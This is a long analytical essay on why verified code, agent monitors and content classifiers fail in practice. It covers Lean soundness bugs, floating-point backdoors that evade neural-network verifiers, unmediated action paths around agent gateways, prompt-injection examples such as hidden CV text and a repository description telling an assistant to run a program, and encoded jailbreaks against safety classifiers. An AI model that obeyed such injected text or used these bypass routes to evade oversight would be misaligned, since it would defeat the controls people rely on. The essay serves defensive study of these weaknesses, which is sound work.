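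In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a fuzzing experiment on lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, because the agent might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times. They found no memory faults in the verified code, but found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime and a crash in lean-zip's ZIP archive parser.

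A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a region of memory than fits there, which can corrupt other data or let an attacker take control. Here the cause was an addition. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, including 24 for a header. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which keep only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴. A ZIP file states the size of each item it contains, and a specially made file of 156 bytes can state the largest 64-bit number, *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1. Then

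24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which leaves a remainder of 23. The runtime therefore reserves about 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and then allows the file-reading function to store up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes there. In Lean's logic, whole numbers never wrap around in this way. The error was in the runtime's C++ code, which lean-zip's theorems do not describe. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) lists a fix on 14 April, along with checks that turn future overflows of this kind into crashes.

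The crash in the archive parser had a simpler cause. If a ZIP file states a size of several exabytes, the parser requests that much memory and the process stops. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by comparing the stated size with the size of the file first. Nobody had proved any theorems about lean-zip's parser. The post explains this only after describing the code under test as "purely the verified code", and a user could easily make the same mistake.

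The lack of memory faults is weaker evidence for the proofs than it may seem. Lean prevents many such faults even without proofs, and the tests found no memory corruption in the unproved parser's own code either. In an assessment quoted on kirancodes.me, the agent credited Lean's type system. Checking for wrong output would have tested the theorem more directly, but most of the reported checks were for crashes and memory errors.

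### A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Lean also has two descriptions of strings. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Strings*, a logical model defines how strings behave, while compiled programs use a separate representation with optimised operations. Proofs normally use only the logical model, but native evaluation lets a proof depend on compiled code.

Native evaluation lets Lean avoid running a long calculation in its kernel. The `native_decide` command compiles the calculation and runs it. If the answer is "true", Lean adds that result as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. If the compiled code and the logical definition give different answers for even one value, a user can combine the two answers to derive a contradiction.

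*Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) gives a very short example in which the kernel calculated a 64-bit number as 2⁶⁴ − 1 but native evaluation gave 1, which allowed a proof of False. A developer posted a fix within five hours. In *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, Rute (2025) asked for other ways to prove False with native evaluation, and Robin Arnez replied that such a contradiction could serve as the definition of a compiler bug. In a discussion of array functions that included cmlsharp (2025), Eric Wieser called native evaluation "well-known to have soundness bugs".

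In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which describes a bug in Lean's low-level function for slicing strings. The company took the string *s*, "a truly marvelous proof", and requested a one-byte slice, *t*, at a position far beyond the end of *s*.

- By the logical definition, *t* is the empty string.
- According to the compiled code, *t* = *s*.

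Together these imply that *s* is empty, which is false. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, Lean accepted a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem and displayed its usual blue check marks. The theorem is true, but this argument is no evidence for it. A genuine formal proof from Anthropic takes 13 million lines of Lean.

Lean can print the axioms on which a theorem depends. For this proof, which Trail of Bits named `flt`, the list was:

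`propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`

`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are standard axioms of Lean's logic. The long name refers to the axiom that `native_decide` added, which stated the compiled code's wrong answer as a fact. In February, Breitner announced in *Heads up* (2026) that each native calculation would get its own named axiom like this one, so that readers can find the step that introduced it. Before that, Lean listed a general axiom for trusting the compiler, and the kernel itself called the compiled code.

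The kernel worked correctly here. It checks that a theorem follows from the definitions and axioms it receives, and Fermat's Last Theorem does follow from a false axiom. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that the check marks mean only this, and advises readers to print the axioms and look for any beyond the standard ones. Doing so reveals the slicing bug but not the kernel bug of July 2026. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the kernel bug to prove 0 = 1, and Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms.

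The printed list shows when a proof relies on compiled code, but not when the running program does. This limitation matters more for verified programs than for mathematics. Suppose a program stores a password, and a proof shows that the program reveals nothing when someone requests a position beyond the password's end. If the proof uses only the logical definition of slicing, the list contains only standard axioms, but the compiled program, with the slicing bug, could still return the whole password.

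The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc1* (2026) lists fixes for two faults, an unsafe use of memory and a mismatch between the model and the runtime. Trail of Bits reports that the memory fix took about three hours and the other, five days.

Some projects avoid Lean's compiler. A June 2026 talk from Lean describes SampCert, a verified library that adds random noise to statistics to protect privacy. Its developers wrote a custom extractor, so users must trust the extractor instead of the compiler.

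### Neural networks proved over real numbers

The same kind of mismatch affects proofs about neural networks. A common goal is to prove that small changes to an image cannot change how a network classifies it. For an image *x*\*, let *f*(*x*) be the amount by which the score of the original class exceeds the highest other score. A verifier tries to prove that

for every *x* within distance ε of *x*\*, *f*(*x*) ≥ 0.

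In most such proofs, *f* is a function on real numbers. A computer instead uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds the rest away. Single precision cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, so with ordinary rounding

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0,

whereas double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations matters too. In double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and some do not use the same order every time.

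Researchers have known for years that rounding can defeat these proofs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed a method of searching for inputs that disprove a verifier's robustness claims. They started from synthetic images, according to *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022). The later paper reports such failures for unaltered test images, within the distance certified as safe.

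In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its results are correct for the network computed in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they are correct for the network as it runs. To show the difference, they took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added small calculations that detect the numerical precision or the order of addition. These calculations could switch on a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers.

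One of these networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, scored 0.11 per cent when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten.

The hardest detector to catch added 512 ones, then added and subtracted a large number ω (2²⁴ in single precision, 2⁵³ in double). Adding from left to right gives 512. If ω comes first, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result is 0. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration caught the easiest order-dependent backdoor, but all of them missed the backdoor that used this detector and the one that depended on precision. None of the tested environments triggered the hardest backdoor, so the behaviour the verifiers missed in that case was possible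 but had not been observed.

Running the verifier with exact arithmetic would not solve the problem, because the verifier would still analyse *f* and not the deployed network. Szász and colleagues think practical soundness will require strong assumptions about the environment. For example, if a deployment always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding, a verifier can follow the same steps and obtain valid bounds. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, for which developers can bound the rounding error.

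They deliberately built their networks to be malicious. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores only slightly, so it is most likely to matter when *f*(*x*) is close to zero. But a supplier could use their method to hide harmful behaviour from a verifier.

### Did verification succeed in these cases?

A defender of formal methods could argue that most of these cases show that verification works. The protocols, CompCert's middle end and lean-zip's compression code all survived determined testing, and nearly all the bugs were in places that nobody had proved correct. kirancodes.me describes the lack of memory faults in the verified code as the remarkable result of the experiment.

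Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified distributed systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The comparison with verified systems is rough, since the unverified ones are much larger and have far more users, but the researchers give a plausible reason why verified systems would have fewer protocol bugs. A verified component can violate a proved property only if its code contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains a matching mistake that hides it.

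However, a proved property can fail only if the checker or the model is wrong, so when it holds in practice, that mainly confirms the checker and the model. The absence of protocol bugs is more informative because it suggests that the specifications captured most of what the protocols were supposed to do. The reply that the proved parts held also works poorly for neural networks. A proof over real numbers is about a function that no computer executes, so no part of the deployed network has been proved.

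The evidence is stronger for verified components than for the systems that contain them. Verification removed kinds of error that are common in comparable software, most clearly in CompCert. None of these studies measured whether a complete system with a verified core fails less often than a similar system without one. The Verdi server that lost 2,000 events would give its clients wrong answers even though the protocol was correct.

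Reducing unverified code seems to help. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three distributed systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no shim bugs in it. They also built tests aimed mainly at the interfaces, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. Developers can therefore focus their testing on a small part of the system, but attackers can focus there too, and AI has made the bugs easier to find. The Claude agent found the overflow in Lean's runtime over a weekend, and Trail of Bits found the string-slicing bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

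## Monitors that check only some of what an agent does and reads

Engineers often put a monitor around software they cannot verify, including most AI agents. The monitor applies a decision rule to each request that reaches it. Even a provably correct rule has no effect on an action that bypasses the monitor. It also has no effect on text that enters the language model's context (everything the model reads before producing its next output) without being screened or marked as untrusted.

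### The reference monitor

The standard for such checks comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson proposed a **reference monitor**. Whenever a running program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the program's user is allowed to do so. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test.

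Many computers of the time already had a partial check in hardware, which confined each user's program to its own part of memory. This generally worked, but the operating system usually ran without that restriction because it needed to reach all of memory. Anderson found that successful attacks depended on an unauthorised access by the attacker's program or by the operating system acting on the attacker's behalf. The check therefore had to apply to the operating system too.

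*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of **complete mediation**: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal use, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of reusing earlier access decisions to save time, since a user's authority may change. They also warned that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may create false confidence in the whole system. Designers can show that nobody can misuse a system only if they have anticipated every possible threat.

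Monitors for AI agents often assume complete mediation instead of establishing it. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims all three of Anderson's properties for a program that checks an agent's tool calls, but its claim of complete mediation depends on the deployment having no alternative path. *CONTINUITY* (2026) makes this condition explicit by limiting its proof to outlets that require a valid permit. When its test included a direct alternative path, the forbidden effect occurred even though every mechanism on the normal path worked correctly.

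The number of paths is also hard to determine. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents' tool use, withdraws an earlier claim that the monitor mediated all 123 paths. A recount in July 2026 found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated. Some of the other 16 may be harmless, but the author acknowledges six gaps in the handling of ordinary programs' requests to the operating system.

### A gateway that checks only remote calls

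Suppose a coding agent runs on a developer's computer. It reaches some of its tools over the network through a gateway, a program that reads each request and either forwards or refuses it. The gateway refuses requests to delete customer orders from the company's database unless an engineer has approved the deletion. The agent also has tools on the developer's computer, including a database tool that the developer installed months ago and that has its own password for the same database.

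The developer asks the agent to delete old test orders, and the agent writes a search condition that also matches 3,000 real orders. If the agent uses the remote database tool, its request goes through the gateway, which refuses it. If it uses the local tool, the request bypasses the gateway and the tool deletes the real orders too. In that case, the gateway's log is accurate but shows no violation.

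Let A be the set of the agent's actions that take effect, and M the set of actions that reach the gateway. A proof that the gateway's rule is correct establishes that

for every *a* in A ∩ M, *a* is permitted.

The company needs this to hold for every *a* in A. Complete mediation, A ⊆ M, would achieve that, but a better decision rule would not, because the rule applies only to actions in M. Isolation has failed here, as it did when the travel agent found the family's card number.

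The company could also send the local tool's requests through the gateway. But the agent runs scripts, edits files and starts other programs, and some of these actions may reach the database too. *Metis* (2026) concludes that a gate must report which paths it mediates, because different tools can produce the same effect through different checks.

### Fifteen action paths and eight placements

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) describes a method for producing such a report. It lists 15 action paths, which are routes by which an AI agent's decision can take effect outside the AI model. These include calls to remote and local tool servers, direct network connections, new processes, other agents and scheduled jobs. It then compares eight designs for placing a control, including one with no control.

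Several designs place the control in the harness, the software that surrounds the language model and runs its tools. Another places it in the operating-system kernel, which handles programs' requests to use files, networks and other programs. An action is "checked" if it crosses a point where the control makes a decision. It is "bypassed" if it takes effect without crossing such a point, and "prevented" if something outside the control's policy, such as a ban on direct network connections, blocks it.

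| Placement | Paths checked | Paths prevented | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | 0 | Full content of each tool request |
| The same, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 1 | Full content of each tool request |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | Full content of each tool request |
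| Harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | Tool name, inputs and session |
| Permission checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | Tool name, inputs, session and request content |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | Values of the tool's inputs |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

These numbers come from analysis of the designs and exclude paths whose outcome depends on deployment details. The gateway in the database example has the second placement. Gateways were the largest group among the existing systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified, while research systems such as Progent and CaMeL act inside the harness.

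Five paths escape every placement above the kernel:

- file and network operations that a tool inside the harness performs directly;
- requests to a helper program on the same computer, which acts on them or passes them on;
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler or another long-running service;
- processes that keep running after the tool call that started them has ended;
- requests that a tool server sends back into the harness.

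Adding a gateway to the harness's permission checks does not help with these paths, because they cross neither.

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions through a real harness without a language model, so that every run was the same. Before each run, they confirmed that the control refused an action it was supposed to refuse, because actions would have appeared to bypass a control that had not finished starting. They compared the control's own log with a separate sensor's record of what the kernel did, and accepted a denial only if that record showed that the action had not happened.

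Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, used the network directly or accessed credentials. Permission checks plus Microsoft's gateway covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check. The kernel record confirmed that a gateway combined with a network block prevented the two direct network actions.

For the kernel placement, Toyoda and colleagues used the control from Zheng, Wu and colleagues' *ActPlane* (2026). It checked seven actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed eight others, which were all seven tool calls and a network message of a type it did not monitor. Toyoda and colleagues report that the runs confirmed their analysis, but for the kernel this is true only if the 13 paths in the table are an upper limit. A kernel control can check an event only where its developers have installed a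 hook, a point at which their code runs.

The two sets of gaps hardly overlapped. If the permission checks, the gateway and ActPlane had run together and behaved as they did separately, only the network message would have got past them. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers but did not test this combination.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the 15 test actions exercised only four of the 15 paths. Of the five paths that escape every placement above the kernel, the tests exercised only direct operations by the harness, so the claims about the other four rest on analysis alone. The list of paths came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models, and nothing proves that it is complete. Even when an action is checked, a classifier can misread it, and several actions that pass separately can be harmful together.

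### More events, less content

Of the placements in the table, the kernel has the most checked paths but provides the least information about each action. When an agent reads the file /data/r.txt, a gateway receives a request that names the tool, read_file, and gives its inputs. The kernel receives a request from some process to open /data/r.txt, which doesn't show which tool call caused it or what the agent was trying to do. The kernel's records also include events from unrelated programs. In the database example, a kernel control could detect that the local tool had connected to the database, but not that it was deleting 3,000 orders.

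This limits which rules a kernel control can enforce. Zheng and colleagues examined the instructions for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 policies, such as "run the full test suite before committing". About 45 per cent depended only on events that their kernel control, ActPlane, could monitor. Another 38 per cent required inspecting the contents of files, which ActPlane does not do, and 17 per cent were about things such as reasoning or writing style.

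The kernel has a clear advantage for rules it can express. Zheng and colleagues tested 38 such rules on 114 recorded runs that broke them. Some runs broke a rule directly through a tool call, while others did so inside a script or behind a command that looked harmless. Three kinds of check on tool calls detected between 34 and 40 per cent of the violations, and almost none of those behind harmless-looking commands. ActPlane detected 77.2 per cent, and 94.7 per cent after an AI agent revised the rules that had missed violations. The researchers chose the mix of runs to include indirect violations, so these percentages do not show how often such violations occur in ordinary work.

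Choosing a better interface to monitor can also ease the trade-off. An agent that operates a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot easily distinguish a purchase from a harmless action. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that instead applies its rules to the browser's messages to websites, which show more clearly what the agent is doing.

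*AgentBouncer* (2026) tries to combine kernel-level monitoring with an understanding of the task. It intercepts programs' requests to the kernel while a tool runs. If a preset profile does not cover a request, a language model judges whether the request is necessary and safe, given the user's task and the tool call. This supplies much of the missing context, but it gives up Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can analyse a language model well enough to prove that it decides correctly. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, if a monitor is right 99 per cent of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1 per cent of cases.

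*AgentBouncer* also stores its decisions and reuses them for the rest of the run, the kind of shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. A request that was safe at the start may be unsafe after the agent has read a stranger's web page, so stored approvals would need updating at that point.

### A monitor in everyday use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people stop paying close attention. In auto mode a classifier decides instead, but it doesn't check tools that only read. It also doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review those in the project's version history. The system let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond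 its user's wishes.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to cancel "my stale job" when the queue also contained other people's jobs. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 93 of them were file edits that the classifier never evaluated.

Of the 142 unsafe actions, auto mode blocked 27 and allowed 115. The classifier had evaluated 64 of those 115 and wrongly passed them. The other 51 were file edits that it never checked, so even a perfect classifier would have let through 36 per cent of the unsafe actions. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, the agent edited the file that recorded the system's state because that was the easiest way to do what the user had asked, not because it was trying to evade monitoring.

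Ji and colleagues designed their requests to be hard and put the files that controlled jobs and services inside the project folder, so their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent. Most ordinary edits to source code carry less risk. But the test shows that Anthropic's exemption relies on edits inside the project folder having no immediate effect elsewhere.

A monitor can also receive a request without information about its effects. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a specific tool. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested, but the tool also overwrote one of the project's source files. The tool was a compiled program, so its text did not reveal this. The paper's system gives the approver a short report of the command's effects. In this case, the report showed the overwritten file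 and led to a block.

### What the agent reads

Text that an agent reads can change what it does next, so its inputs need checking as well as its actions. *Kairos* (2026), for instance, runs its monitor on every incoming and outgoing event. The main danger from inputs is **indirect prompt injection**, in which an attacker without direct access to an AI system writes something that the system later treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text that tells the model to approve it for interview.

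If the language model controls tools, such a text can cause an action. In *SoK*, Dehghantanha (2026) imagines a user who asks a coding assistant to find a popular software project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's description that tells the AI to download and run a program. The assistant makes this instruction part of its plan and runs the program. Screening the description or checking the command before it ran might have stopped the attack.

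Programmers can reliably prevent an older attack of this type. Many websites use databases that accept commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds a command by joining its own text to a visitor's, the visitor can type something that changes the command. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never interprets it as an instruction. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this with the telephone network, where callers could once imitate control signals by whistling. In the 1980s a new system moved those signals to a channel separate from callers' voices.

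This cure works because SQL's grammar determines which parts of a command are instructions and which are data. Natural language has no such grammar. "Run the tests before you commit" has the same form whether it comes from the user, a project's documentation or an attacker. A language model receives all its text as a single sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can put tags around untrusted text and train the model to prioritize its user, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But the tags are part of the same sequence, and no separate mechanism forces the model to follow them, so David C thinks developers may never prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection.

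An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it reads, because it has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising a software issue, learns that the issue depends on a second one, and usefully decides to summarise both. They argue that helpful and harmful instructions differ in where they came from and how far they change the task. The wording alone does not reveal the source, so the system has to record it when the text arrives.

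A detector in Claude Code's auto mode scans web pages, files and other tool outputs, and adds a warning if something looks like an attack, but the text still reaches the agent. The classifier that checks the agent's actions receives no tool outputs, so an attacker's text cannot influence it directly. Anthropic accepts that the classifier therefore lacks some context. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, which the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that ID or made it up.

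Proofs about prompt injection also depend on what happens when text arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers an agent whose plan is fixed before it reads anything untrusted. Alice asks the agent to summarise an e-mail, and its plan includes looking up her account number. The e-mail contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number, which would reveal the number to the attacker. To prevent this, a monitor withdraws the web-fetching tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted content.

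Dongol proved, with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that a general version of this defence works. The monitor must permanently withdraw every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the agent's first read of untrusted text. An attacker who reads the agent's messages then learns no more than the agent would have revealed if its language model never obeyed untrusted text. The theorem holds whichever texts the model treats as instructions, provided that each injection causes a single call and the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. It does not cover attacks that make the agent do something harmful without leaking information.

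The theorem assumes that every tool call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor. In one possible boundary failure, the attacker's text arrives in a calendar invitation, and the developers have marked the calendar as a trusted source. The monitor then registers no untrusted read and leaves the web-fetching tool available. When the agent sends out Alice's account number, the call passes through the monitor, which allows it.

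*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes a system that reduces this risk. It marks each item with its source on entry, and before an action with outside effects, it checks the marks on everything that contributed to the action. Items that escape marking, such as data held by a browser plugin, are treated as untrusted by default. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended defaults of this kind because a mistake then tends to block a legitimate action, which people soon notice. The default would protect Alice if the developers had forgotten to mark the calendar, but not if they had wrongly marked it as trusted.

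## Classifiers that miss harmful content in encoded text

A classifier can check every text that an AI model reads or writes and still miss a harmful one, because the classifier and the model can interpret the same text differently. Suppose a school gives its pupils a tutor built on a language model, with a classifier meant to block requests for the answers to next week's exam. The supplier trained the classifier on English text. When a pupil writes the request in Welsh, the classifier scores it as harmless, and the language model, which handles Welsh well, supplies the answers.

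Let classifier(*x*) be the meaning that the classifier recovers from a text *x*, and model(*x*) the meaning that the AI model recovers. Good test results in English support the claim that

if classifier(*x*) is harmful, the classifier blocks *x*.

The school needs something else:

if model(*x*) is harmful, the classifier blocks *x*.

The second statement follows from the first only if classifier(*x*) is harmful whenever model(*x*) is. The Welsh request is a counterexample, and more training on English requests would not help. The tutor's answers have the same problem, with the pupil as the other reader.

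Text is "encoded" here if the AI model or the user can recover a meaning from it that the classifier misses. Examples include a cipher, an unusual language or a request scattered through a long document. A prompt injection can also be encoded, but in most research on this problem the attacker is the user. If a supplier gave a statistical bound that covered only English requests, harm from a Welsh request would fall outside the bound and be a boundary failure. Most classifiers come only with test results, so their failures are informal counterparts of boundary failures.

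### Programs that read the same input differently

Computer security has an older version of this problem. A parser is a program that turns text into a structure other software can use. When two parsers interpret the same text differently, researchers call the difference a parser differential. An attacker can exploit it by writing text that is harmless as parsed by the program that checks it, but harmful as parsed by the program that acts on it.

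*CBCL* (2026), which proposes a restricted language for messages between AI agents, credits Sassaman and colleagues with founding language-theoretic security, the field that studies such mismatches. It also cites an attack by Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman on the certificates that identify websites. A certificate authority reads the name in a request before signing, and a browser reads it later. If their parsers extract different names, an attacker may obtain a valid certificate for someone else's site.

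The closest parallel to a content classifier is an intrusion detector, which scans network traffic for attacks. *A Grammatical Inference Approach to Language-Based Anomaly Detection in XML* (2013) explains that engineers usually build detectors for a class of formal languages simple enough to analyse quickly. The attacks may belong to a larger class or sit several layers deep in nested formats. The paper attributes missed attacks and false alarms to this mismatch.

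For simple formats, a proof can rule out the mismatch. *Certified Splitting* (2026) considers programs that divide text into tokens, the smallest units that a parser handles. If two such programs define their tokens by regular patterns, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, an algorithm can decide whether they ever divide an input differently and return such an input if one exists. An engineer could run this check on two web servers before connecting them.

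Nobody can run it on a classifier and a language model, because neither has a grammar that defines how it interprets its input. *Grammars for Free* (2022) summarises the field's usual remedy as keeping input languages minimally powerful and matching each parser to its language. That is practical for a tool call with three fields, but not for a general-purpose chatbot, which people use partly because it accepts whatever language, notation or program code they have. A user can even define a new notation in the prompt.

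### Judging an answer together with its request

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow. The earlier design had one classifier for the user's request and another that received only the AI model's answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two classes of attack that got past this design. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through harmless text and rely on the AI model to reassemble it. Output obfuscation attacks lead the AI model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without the request. In those cases, the output classifier lacked information the user had.

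The new design uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates the request first, then evaluates each small batch of the answer together with the request as the AI model writes it. To compare the designs, Anthropic offered bounties of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks, which are ways to get an AI model to give answers that its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected AI model would give.

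| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand queries. Four attacks on the earlier design got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

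These numbers are small enough that, if both designs had the same underlying rate and every query were an independent attempt, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four. The designs also differed in more than context. The exchange classifier used a larger language model to judge answers than the earlier output classifier did, which could explain part of the gain. The two designs guarded different AI models as well, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

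Including the later designs strengthens the evidence, because they also judge answers in context. Together, the three newer designs had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Under the same assumptions, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. But attackers usually refine one idea over many queries, so the attempts were not really independent.

The two-stage design saves money by screening every exchange with a cheap classifier and sending about 10 per cent of them to a stronger one. No participant in the bounty programme found a single attack that drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as those of an unprotected AI model. But according to a footnote, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that consistently work on most questions in a domain. Finding them took substantial effort and automated tools.

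In the final system, a monitor of the AI model's internal activity replaces the low-compute classifier. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. In a month's trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, compared with 0.38 per cent for the original version that Anthropic described in 2025. The attack results came from the same kind of bounty programme that had missed the experts' jailbreaks of the two-stage design, so they are weaker evidence of how well the system would resist a determined specialist than of how well it resists the kind of people who took part.

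Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the infrastructure around the classifiers could act as effective jailbreaks, much as bugs in a runtime can make a verified program fail.

### An impossibility theorem for filters

Better classifiers narrow the gap, but there are AI models for which no fast outside filter can close it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved this from five premises:

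- **An untrusted AI model.** Some prompts lead the AI model to produce harmful outputs.
- **Varied innocent prompts.** Innocent users send many different prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them. Without this premise, a filter could succeed by blocking everything.
- **A faster filter.** The filter runs significantly faster than the AI model.
- **No access to internals.** The filter's developers may send the AI model queries during training, but the filter cannot use the AI model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or its architecture.
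- **Time-lock puzzles.** There are puzzles that anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve quickly.

Under these premises, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist an AI model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter of this kind can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

The speed premise matches common practice. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that companies like filters because they are cheap and easy to add, and that filters must be smaller and faster than the AI model to keep these advantages. Ball and colleagues add that if a filter were as powerful as the AI model, people could use the filter's model instead, and would then have to make that model safe.

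#### Time-lock puzzles

The best-known time-lock puzzle comes from Rivest, Shamir and Wagner in 1996. Its creator picks two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* and a starting number *r*. The solver must square *r*, keep the remainder after division by *n*, and repeat this *t* times. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do not seem to help. The creator has a shortcut. Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can replace the enormous exponent 2^*t* by its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

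If *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver squares *r* ten times modulo 55 and gets 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 4 × 10 = 40, keeps the remainder 24, and calculates 2²⁴ mod 55, which is also 16. The creator saves little work here, but if *t* is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings and the creator only a few thousand steps. Nobody has proved that solvers lack a shortcut, but cryptographers believe it because decades of work have not produced one.

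Formally, "significantly faster" means taking at most about *t*^ε sequential steps, for some constant ε below 1. A program with this limit can do almost no better than guessing which of two solutions a puzzle contains, even with polynomially many processors. If ε were 0.5 and *t* were 10¹⁰, the limit would be 100,000 steps. The theorem concerns growth as *t* increases, so it does not establish that a filter with a tenth of the AI model's computing budget is weak enough to fail.

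#### The idea of the proof

At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and random bits determine which one it writes. An attacker can replace those bits with others that only look random, and the resulting text will look just as ordinary.

In the proof, the replacement bits contain a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution as the key. The resulting text might be an everyday question. Ball and colleagues construct an AI model with an added routine that recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If the decryption fails, as it almost always does for an innocent prompt, the model answers the visible question normally.

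A filter that could separate these prompts from harmless ones could also distinguish puzzles from random bits. It would have to do so in much less time than solving a puzzle takes, which the last premise rules out. The filter therefore fails even if its developers know exactly how the attack works.

### What the theorem leaves open

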